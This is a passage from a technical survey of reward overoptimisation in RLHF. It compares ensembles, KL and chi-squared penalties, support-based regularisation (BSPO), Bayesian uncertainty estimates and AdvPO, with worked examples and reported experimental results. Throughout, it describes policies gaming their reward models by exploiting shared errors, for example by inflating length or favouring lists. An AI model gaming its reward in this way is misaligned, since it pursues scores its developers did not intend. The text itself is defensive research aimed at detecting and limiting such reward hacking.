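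The growing disagreement that both Coste and Eisenstein found is compatible with the claim that members extrapolate alike, because the members' shared error can grow faster than their disagreement. Suppose three members give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each standard deviation by which a summary exceeds the average length. For a summary one standard deviation longer than average, the mean score is 1.0 and the standard deviation between members is 0.08. At five standard deviations, the mean is 5.0 and the spread is 0.41. Disagreement has grown fivefold, but subtracting it still leaves a reward of 4.6, so the policy gains by writing longer summaries. A variance penalty grows with the square of the excess length, but with λ = 0.5 it would outweigh the gain from further length only beyond 150 standard deviations.

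That an ensemble treats agreement as low uncertainty follows from how it computes uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out the consequences. They split each member's error into a part c that all J members share and an independent part uⱼ of its own. Both parts vary from response to response. Averaging the scores leaves an error with variance

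Var(c) + Var(uⱼ)/J

while the expected disagreement between members, measured as their variance around the mean score, is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(uⱼ)

The shared error c does not appear in the second formula. With five members, Var(c) = 1 and Var(uⱼ) = 0.25, the averaged score has an error variance of 1.05, but the disagreement is only 0.2. If each member had the same total error variance but the members' errors were independent, the error variance of the average would be 0.25 and the disagreement would be 1.0. The ensemble with less disagreement is much less accurate. Its five members reduce error only as much as 1.2 independent members would, and adding more can't bring the error variance below 1.

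Afrin and Shihab also proved that no calculation on the members' scores alone can identify the shared error. If every member scores lists two points above paragraphs, people may prefer lists by that much, or they may be indifferent and every member may be wrong by two points. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human labels, or an additional assumption about the errors. Distance-aware methods assume that errors tend to be larger farther from the data.

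Eisenstein and colleagues recommended measures of shift for future work, pointing to Gaussian processes for preferences and to prediction intervals corrected for covariate shift. They did not test whether such measures would do better than ensemble disagreement. Agreement between reward models can't lower a measure that depends only on the responses and the reference set. Such a measure can still miss the drift if its features leave out what changed, or if the responses that the policy now favours were already common enough in the data.

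Eisenstein and colleagues also conjectured, but did not test, that the same failure "may occur" in two other methods. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units each time it scores a response, and uses the spread over repeated passes as the uncertainty. An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input, called an epistemic index, and different values of the index give different rewards for the same response. Neither method explicitly ties the spread to distance from the data. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) illustrates the concern, because its reward models with an epistemic index all use the same fixed features from the language model Gemini Nano. If those features barely distinguish two responses, changing the index is unlikely to separate them.

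### Whether more diverse ensembles would solve the problem

Defenders of ensembles can argue that the members tested so far were too similar, and that more diverse members would disagree far from the data. The gains from varied pretraining support this, but pretraining several language models is expensive.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to build a diverse ensemble with fewer parameters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by keeping its original weight matrices fixed and adding to each the product BA of two much smaller matrices. These added matrices often total less than 1% of the original model's size, so an ensemble needs only one large model and a set of small matrices for each member. Zhai and colleagues found that such ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, which they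 attributed to the members' similarity.

They stack the members' A matrices and encourage a high nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values, relative to the stack's overall size. If two members each have a single row of length 1, the nuclear norm is 1.41 when the rows are identical and 2 when they are at right angles. They then subtract a multiple of the standard deviation between members from the reward, and report that this penalty was important for reducing overoptimisation on two datasets. But encouraging a high nuclear norm makes the members' parameters differ, which doesn't guarantee that their scores will differ on the responses a drifting policy produces.

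Random priors are a more direct way to make ensemble members disagree far from the data. Each member gets its own random function, and training changes its predictions only where needed to fit the data. One of the ensembles in *RewardUQ* does something similar by penalising each head for moving away from its random starting weights. If the preference data contain no tables, for example, the weights on a feature for tables stay near their random starting values, and the members disagree about tables. But the data contain many summaries of different lengths. If longer summaries tend to win, every member learns to reward length whatever its starting weights, and random priors do little to stop the members from extrapolating that preference in the same way.

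*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make their mistakes differ. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This evidence is indirect because both papers tested question answering, not reward models. But developers build reward models from language models, so ensemble members from different developers may be less independent than they appear.

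The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that ensembles cannot fully eliminate reward hacking when their members share error patterns, though it relies on experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues for evidence that diversity helps.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) put the diversity inside one reward model. They copied parts of a fine-tuned model into eight "experts" per layer, trained them on preferences and merged them into a single network by weighted averaging. During PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the versions trained with four or six active experts generally achieved higher gold scores than ensembles of four models with different seeds, under all three rules for combining the ensemble's scores. The gold scores still declined after their peaks, and the gold model had been trained on the same preference data. The merged model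 gives only one score per response, so there is no disagreement to use for detecting drift.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result for epistemic neural networks, a potential 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency over RLHF on a fixed dataset. The method used an epistemic neural network to choose which responses to have labelled, and updated the models as labels arrived. The uncertainty estimates therefore seem useful for deciding what to ask people. Because new labels kept arriving during training, the experiment does not test whether the estimates would detect drift away from a fixed set of comparisons.

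## How far the policy has moved: KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and coverage

Most RLHF runs already include a measure of shift that doesn't depend on whether reward models agree. It is the KL divergence, which compares the policy π with the reference policy π_ref as whole distributions. For a prompt x, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where the average runs over responses y from the policy. If every response the policy writes is twice as probable as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

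A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. Adding up the differences in log-probability over a response's tokens gives the log ratio in the formula. Developers subtract β times this ratio from the response's reward, so the policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by 7.4 when β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

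### How quality changes with KL

Best-of-n selection has no β, but its KL divergence follows from n. Rank the possible responses by reward and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the reference policy, u is uniform, while the best of n responses has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.17 nats for n = 64 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. If some responses repeat or tie, the formula is an upper bound.

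Gao and colleagues plotted their gold scores against d = √KL. Moving a normal distribution by m standard deviations costs m²/2 nats, so the square root grows in proportion to the size of the move. They fitted the change in gold score with two curves:

- Best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon it declines. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n quality would peak at 6.25 nats (n ≈ 1,400) and return to its starting level at 25 nats.

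Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach similar scores, so the same number of nats did not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

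### The reference policy may not have written the preference data

The KL penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference policy, not from the preference data used to train the reward model. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses separate symbols for the reference policy and the policy that generated the compared responses, because the two can differ. In the Reddit project, the posters wrote some of the compared summaries, so a policy that learns to write more like them incurs a KL penalty even though it is moving towards the preference data.

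The penalty can also be too low. Suppose the reference policy sometimes answers in French, but people compared only English responses. A policy that keeps answering in French at the same rate incurs no penalty for doing so, even though the reward model's training data has no labels for those answers.

### Why a small KL can hide a large error

Even if the reference policy wrote all of the preference data, a small KL does not guarantee a small reward error. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of one in a million. The policy raises this to 1% and scales every other probability down by 1% to make room. The KL divergence is

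0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats

The policy now writes the response 10,000 times as often, but the KL divergence uses the logarithm of this factor, which is 9.2, and weights it by the response's probability under the policy, which is only 1%. Any particular long response usually has a probability far below one in a million, so a kind of response, such as an answer in verse, is a more realistic example. The arithmetic is the same if the policy raises the probability of every such answer by the same factor.

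Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

where the average again runs over the policy's responses. In the example, the rare response contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so χ² is about 100.

The advantage of χ² is that it limits how much the reward model's error can grow. Let e(y) be the size of the error on response y, and let w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the same ratio that importance weighting uses to refit reward models. The mean error under the policy equals the mean of w·e under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. The mean square of w under the reference policy is 1 + χ², so

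mean error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under π_ref

The example nearly reaches this bound. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 10 points on the rare response and right on everything else. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is √(0.000001 × 100) = 0.01, and its mean error under the policy is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The bound is √101 × 0.01, or about 0.1005. A test on 100,000 responses from the reference policy would have about a 10% chance of including the response that causes the error.

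KL can also bound the mean error, but only if there is a limit on how large errors can get. If no error exceeds 10 points, Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in mean error to 10 × √(KL/2), or about 2 points here. That is 20 times the actual error. The two divergences can also rank policies differently by how far they have moved. Best-of-64 selection has a KL of 3.17 nats, almost 40 times the example's, but a smaller χ² of 31.

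### Coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this relationship in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They measure how well the preference data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient C, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, which equals 1 + χ² as defined above. A high C means poor coverage. A policy that always gives the same response, with a reference probability of 50%, has C = 2, and the policy in the example has C ≈ 101. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the paper's version of the bound is on the error in the reward difference between a response from the policy and one from the reference policy.

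If ε is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy, the reward model can overstate a policy's reward by at most about ε√C. Subtracting a penalty of βC reduces this bound to ε√C − βC, which is at most ε²/(4β) for any C. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the penalised score can overstate the true reward by at most 0.05 points. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because C can be very large while KL is small.

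Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 50% and two rare responses 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. A fourth response gets the rest. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the reward model may then give the high score to the wrong rare response. If it does, the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.072 gives that response a probability of 50%. Adding χ² to the penalty cuts this to 0.4% and gives the safe response 99%. A larger β makes the KL-penalised policy safer but leaves more probability on the fourth response, so the safe response never gets more than about 94%.

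Their algorithm, χPO, applies the combined penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. They tested χPO and DPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy and used GPT-4o to judge the results against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
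| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results are too close to separate, given standard errors of one to two points, but χPO does much less damage when the penalty is weak or training is long. Some of that advantage comes from a stronger overall penalty, since χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL at the same β.

The theory assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. If other models generated them, the relevant ratio is between the policy and the distribution of the preference data, which developers often don't know.

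Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption, which is that the score correlates with the true reward on responses from a base policy. Suppose both have a variance of 1 under that policy and a correlation of c. The part of the score unrelated to the true reward then has a variance of 1 − c², and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far optimisation can inflate it:

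gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − c²) · χ²)) / c

If c = 0.8 and scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 selection raises the score by 1.03 standard deviations with a χ² of 1.29, so true reward must rise by at least 0.44. Best-of-64 raises the score by 2.34 with a χ² of 31, and under the bound, true reward could fall by as much as 1.26. If the true reward and the error were both normal and independent, true reward would rise by 1.87. The bound covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, so a penalty based on it can be far too large when the errors are harmless.

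Laidlaw and colleagues found that training with χ² penalties often led to higher true reward than training with KL penalties, and worked over a wider range of penalty strengths, in tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. Their method compares policies by the situations they reach as well as the actions they take. For a language model, this means comparing distributions of responses if a whole response counts as one action.

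### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can contain reward errors depends on how often the reference policy produces responses with extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. When the high rewards come from errors, such a policy may be no better than the reference policy.

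The construction moves a small amount of probability to extreme rewards. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 5/t. This adds at least 5 points to the average reward for any t. As t increases from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL falls from about 0.07 nats to about 0.00014 nats, while χ² rises from about 25,000 to 25 million, so a χ² penalty would rule these policies out.

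The result is more favourable when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, if true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice. They also acknowledge that a bounded reward would prevent the problem, and that training might not find their harmful policies because many other policies also score highly.

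To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. This suggests light-tailed errors, but only indirectly, because the tests measured the distribution of scores, not errors. Ordinary sampling also reveals little about responses as rare as one in a million.

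### The case for KL, and its main weakness

KL has practical advantages over χ² and learned measures of distance. It adds little compute because training needs only one extra pass of the reference policy over each response. The log ratio for each response is exact, and only the average over responses is an estimate. KL is also hard to exploit, because a policy can lower the penalty only by writing text to which the reference policy assigns higher probability.

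Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence for this last advantage. They searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. A KL penalty therefore works well against gibberish, but it is weaker against errors on text that is rare but plausible, like the one-in-a-million response.

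χ² is much harder to use with long responses because it averages the ratio itself. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the log ratio is 9.8 but the ratio is about 17,000. A few responses can therefore dominate the average. In the one-in-a-million example, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing the rare one, in which case the estimate of χ² is about 0 instead of 100.

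The main objection to KL is that it also penalises harmless rewording. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly" and the rest with "Sure". A policy that always opens with "Certainly" has a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, even if nothing else in its answers changes. This is larger than the KL from best-of-64 selection. χ² has the same problem, with a value of 99 in this example. Both measures depend only on how much the probabilities change, not on whether the change affects the reward model's accuracy.

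Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, raise a similar objection to a best-of-n method that keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the original one. They argue that the method penalises all unfamiliar responses, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, so it rejects some better ones. Their alternative penalises individual responses using the reward model's internal features.

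### Estimating the support of the preference data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure how far the policy has moved from the preference data instead of from the reference policy. They check whether a response is in the data's support, the set of responses that the process behind the data could have produced. The policy can then change how often it generates supported responses without penalty.

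Their reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token and adds one that outputs a score. Training fits the score to people's choices between responses, and fits the token predictions to those responses. In theory, a token is supported if its probability in the data is above zero, but in practice they require the predicted probability to exceed 0.0001. A response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token.

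PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from a partly written response. Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), trains the critic to predict a fixed low value, −15 in the experiments, immediately after an unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. They proved that, for a policy that uses only supported tokens, the values the critic should predict are the same as in ordinary training. An idealised version of the method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

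They first tested whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. They trained smaller proxy models on 30,000 examples relabelled by a gold model with 8 billion parameters. They then ran ordinary PPO three times and compared the policy's responses with those of the initial model. The table shows how often the proxy preferred the same response as the gold model.

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
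|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

This is direct evidence that a measure of distance from the preference data can track reward error during optimisation. But the test does not separate the effect of support from the effects of further optimisation and response length. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued, so the table partly compares early responses with later, more heavily optimised ones. Longer responses also have more chances to contain an improbable token, and PPO's responses grew to nearly the maximum length.

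With proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, BSPO reached higher gold scores than ordinary PPO, a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models. Its gold score kept rising at KL values where policies trained with only a KL penalty had begun to overoptimise. In another test, Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o as the judge. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The initial model was rated 1178. Halfway through training, ordinary PPO was rated 1182, taking the minimum score of an ensemble gave 1202, and BSPO was rated 1225. By the end, PPO had fallen to 1164 and the ensemble method to 1195, while BSPO had risen to 1254.

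Support is a cruder measure than distance. A response whose 200 tokens each have a probability of 0.0002 counts as supported, even though the full response is extremely improbable. One unusual surname can also make an ordinary answer unsupported. BSPO worked well with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 but improved more slowly with thresholds ten times below or above that range. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no response that the reward model can judge reliably.

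BSPO also does nothing to stop familiar responses from becoming too common, such as the lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. If the reference policy wrote lists 8% of the time, raising their share to 50% would add at least 0.6 nats of KL, but BSPO would impose no penalty as long as each list used only supported tokens.

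## Posterior variance in the reward model's own features

KL divergence and BSPO's support test depend on how probable a response is, not on how well the preference comparisons determine its reward, which posterior variance is meant to measure. A Bayesian reward model starts with a wide range of possible reward functions and narrows it using the preference data. The posterior variance for a response is high if the functions that still fit the data give it very different scores. An ensemble represents this range with a few reward models, whereas the methods in this section calculate the variance from a formula.

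### Gaussian processes for preferences

The idea is older than large language models. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, gave every item x a hidden utility f(x) and placed a Gaussian process over f, so that similar items have correlated utilities before any comparisons arrive. They assumed that people perceive each utility with some random error and choose the item that seems better. If the errors are normal with variance τ², the probability of preferring item v to item u is

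p(v preferred to u) = G((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2·τ))

where G is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve similar to the one in the Bradley-Terry model.

The exact posterior has no simple formula, so they used the Laplace approximation. For two new items r and s, this gives each utility a mean μ and a variance V, and gives the pair a covariance V_rs. The predicted probability of preferring r is

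G((μ_r − μ_s) / √(2τ² + V_rr + V_ss − 2V_rs))

The term 2τ² is aleatoric because it comes from people's perceptual errors. The three V terms add up to the posterior variance of the utility difference, which is epistemic.

The covariance can greatly change the variance of the difference in utility. Suppose two summaries are unlike anything in the data but almost identical to each other, with V_rr = V_ss = 1 and V_rs = 0.95. Each summary's utility is very uncertain, but the variance of the difference is only 0.1.

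Like other exact Gaussian processes, this one needs too much computation and memory for large datasets. The Reddit project's comparisons involve up to about 130,000 summaries, so the kernel matrix could have 17 billion entries. The method also assumes that a single utility function ranks everything. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) generalised it to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers people who cannot tell similar options apart or who weigh several conflicting utilities.

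### Bayesian logistic regression on frozen features

A Gaussian process takes less computation when its kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, because it then reduces to a linear function with normally distributed weights. A trained reward model built on a language model already has this linear form, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), so researchers can freeze the features φ and apply the Bayesian calculation only to the weights η.

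Before any data arrive, each weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/λ. For comparison i, let Δφᵢ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and let pᵢ = σ(η·Δφᵢ) be the predicted probability of the choice. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

L(η) = −Σᵢ log σ(η·Δφᵢ) + (λ/2)·‖η‖²

This is the usual reward-model loss plus a penalty on large weights. Around its minimum η̂, L is approximately a quadratic bowl, L(η̂) + ½(η − η̂)ᵀΣ(η − η̂), where the matrix Σ holds the second derivatives. The second derivative of −log σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so

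Σ = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Δφᵢ Δφᵢᵀ

where Σᵢ is a sum over comparisons. The normal distribution with this curvature has mean η̂ and covariance Σ⁻¹. (In the SNGP formula, Σ stood for the covariance itself.) For two new responses whose features differ by Δφ, the difference in score has a mean of η̂·Δφ and

variance = ΔφᵀΣ⁻¹Δφ

Building Σ takes one pass through the preference data. With 4,096 features, computing each variance takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running a language model requires. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the method to an output layer with about 512 parameters and uses the variance to choose which comparisons people should label.

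The formula uses differences because comparisons provide no other information. Anything both responses share, such as features that depend only on the prompt, cancels out of every Δφᵢ and the new Δφ, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores adds nothing to the variance.

The variance is epistemic. Every informative comparison reduces it, and comparisons between evenly matched responses reduce it most. Penalising the variance therefore does not steer the policy away from a question just because labellers disagree about it.

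The square root of the variance is a distance between two responses. It gives more weight to differences in directions in which the compared responses hardly differed, because the comparisons provide little information about those directions. The distance can measure how far the policy has moved if one of the two responses is a fixed reference response to the same prompt.

### A two-feature example

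Suppose a reward model has two features, length and formality, and the preference data contain 400 comparisons. In every pair, the responses differ by 1 in length and by 0.1 in formality, and the longer response is more formal in half the pairs. The model gives every choice a probability close to 50%, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is about 0.25. With λ = 1, the entry of Σ for length is 1 + 400 × 0.25 × 1² = 101 and the entry for formality is 1 + 400 × 0.25 × 0.1² = 2. The off-diagonal terms cancel, so Σ = diag(101, 2).

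A longer response at (3, 0) and a more formal one at (0, 3) are both 3 units from a reference response at the origin, but the standard deviation of the score difference from the reference is √(9/101) = 0.30 for the longer response and √(9/2) = 2.12 for the more formal one.

An ensemble can miss this. Suppose five output layers on the same features give formality weights of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. They score the formal response at 2.7, 3, 3, 3 and 3.3, a standard deviation of only 0.21. They agree closely because, with fixed features and a penalty on the weights, the loss has a single minimum, so output layers trained on the same comparisons reach nearly the same weights wherever they start. Refitting each one on its own random resample of the 400 comparisons would raise the standard deviation to about 1.5. Giving each a random prior as well would raise it to about 2.1, because an ensemble built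 this way approximates the posterior.

The difference matters when we optimise the policy. Each unit of formality adds about 1 point to the score and 0.71 to the posterior standard deviation. If the reward is the score minus k standard deviations, the policy stops gaining from formality once k exceeds 1.4. If we used the ensemble's standard deviation instead, k would have to exceed 14.

Where the data are sparse, the estimate depends heavily on λ, which the comparisons do not determine.

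| λ | Standard deviation at (3, 0) | Standard deviation at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.90 |

The standard deviation also keeps growing in proportion to distance, whereas that of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel levels off. But it grows slowly in directions that the data cover well. A response at (20, 0) differs in length from the reference response 20 times as much as any compared pair did, yet its standard deviation is 1.99, slightly less than that of the formal response. Such a low value is justified only if reward is still linear in length that far out.

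### AdvPO

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used a similar measure to train policies. They argued that pretraining gives a language model features that generalise widely, while the output weights depend strictly on the preference data and are therefore the main source of unreliable scores. Their uncertainty for a single response is

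U(x, y) = b·√(φᵀM⁻¹φ), with M = λI + Σ φφᵀ

where the sum runs over every chosen and rejected response in the preference data. They proved that the reward model's error is at most U plus a constant, with a probability that depends on b, if the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition. The method drops the constant because it is the same for every response. In practice they did not calculate b from the theorem. They chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by watching the uncertainty and the reward on validation prompts, so the stated probability no longer applies.

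M is built from single responses, so the uncertainty computed from it can be too small. Suppose the example has a third feature, politeness, and all 800 compared responses have a politeness of 10. The comparisons then provide no information about the weight on politeness. The politeness entry of Σ is λ = 1, so a response 3 units more polite than the reference response has a standard deviation of 3. The politeness entry of M is 1 + 800 × 10² = 80,001, so the same 3-unit difference has an uncertainty of about 0.01 before multiplying by b, ignoring the off-diagonal entries.

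Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO) trains the policy against the worst output weights within the confidence region:

max over π, min over η, of E_π[η·φ] − E_ref[η·φ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to (η − η̂)ᵀM(η − η̂) ≤ b²

E_π averages over the policy's responses and E_ref over a set of reference responses, which can be answers that people preferred or samples from the SFT model. The inner minimum has an exact solution. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus the reference responses' average, the worst-case reward is

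η̂·g − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Reference responses let the policy approach good answers without incurring a penalty. If they were left out, g would be the policy's own average, and the penalty would depend on how far that average is from the origin of feature space, a point with no special meaning.

This is less pessimistic than subtracting U from each response's reward. If the policy's answer is 3 units more formal than the reference on one prompt and 3 units less formal on another, the average difference is zero and AdvPO imposes no penalty. A separate penalty on each response would count both differences. Imposing no penalty makes sense for the average reward, because an error in the weight for formality raises one score by as much as it lowers the other. But individual responses can then drift far in opposite directions without affecting the penalty.

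Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the uncertainty U detects overoptimisation. They used 13-billion-parameter gold models to label data for 7-billion-parameter reward models, flipped 30% of the labels and ran PPO with no KL penalty. They did this on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic HH, a collection of 170,000 conversations with an assistant. On both datasets, U rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score widened. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on the summaries, and using five models did not fix this. An RBF Gaussian process on the same features did about as well as U on the conversations. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the reward model's score and the gold score still agreed.

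This is good evidence that the uncertainty can serve as an alarm for a training run, but weaker evidence that it identifies wrongly scored responses within a batch, because the gap and the uncertainty both tend to grow as training continues.

They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

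| AdvPO against | Anthropic HH | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO with U subtracted from each reward | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| PPO with a penalty from three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

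AdvPO beat every alternative, but much of its lead on the summaries seems to come from the reference responses, since it beat a version without them by almost as much as it beat PPO. Its lead is much smaller over PPO with reference responses, which is the comparison that best isolates the effect of uncertainty. With these sample sizes, neither dataset's result would pass the usual 5% significance test alone, though the two pooled would. The researchers chose the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward, but for AdvPO they also required that uncertainty had not been rising continuously. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from stopping at a better time.

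Subtracting U from each response's reward is a simpler test of the measure. On the summaries, this beat ordinary PPO 50% to 30% and the ensemble penalty 64% to 26%. On the assistant prompts, it won by less, 33.5% to 27% against ordinary PPO and 39.5% to 31% against the ensemble penalty.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that AdvPO needs the reward model's training data, which is often unavailable when the model comes from another developer. Their alternative lets the output weights vary by the same amount in every direction, so in the two-feature example it treats 3 units of length and 3 units of formality as equally uncertain. It gives a response less influence if a small change in the weights would move its score from one side of its prompt's average to the other. The method had the highest win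 rate in most of their gold-model tests, in which AdvPO was one of the baselines. This does not show that information about the preference data is useless, because the two methods also use uncertainty differently during training.

### Uncertainty about the features

Like SNGP, a Bayesian last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features. Developers usually fine-tune the whole reward model on the preference data, so the features depend on those data too.

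Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, extended the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, the small matrices that fine-tuning adds throughout the network. The reward is not linear in these weights, so they approximated it with a straight line around the trained values θ̂:

r(x, y) ≈ r̂(x, y) + J·(θ − θ̂)

Let θ be the LoRA weights and J the gradient of the reward with respect to them. The variance of the reward is JΣ⁻¹Jᵀ, where Σ is now the matrix of second derivatives for the LoRA weights. The last-layer formula has the same form, with the features φ in place of J, because φ is the gradient of η·φ with respect to η. Two responses with the same final features can have different gradients, because the gradients also depend on the earlier layers.

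The main difficulty is the size of Σ, which would have a trillion entries for a million LoRA weights. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes, Laplace-LoRA replaces the full matrix with a Kronecker-factored approximation, which represents each layer's block as a product of two much smaller matrices. The method needs no retraining, but it must compute a gradient as well as a score for each new response. Ono and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to use gradients with respect to all of a reward model's parameters, even with relatively small models.

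Yang and colleagues tested the variance with best-of-n selection. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled response pairs to train a 70-million-parameter reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance from each response's reward score. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Both penalties reduced this decline, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at small n. The penalties also grew with n, as expected if stronger selection favours less familiar responses.

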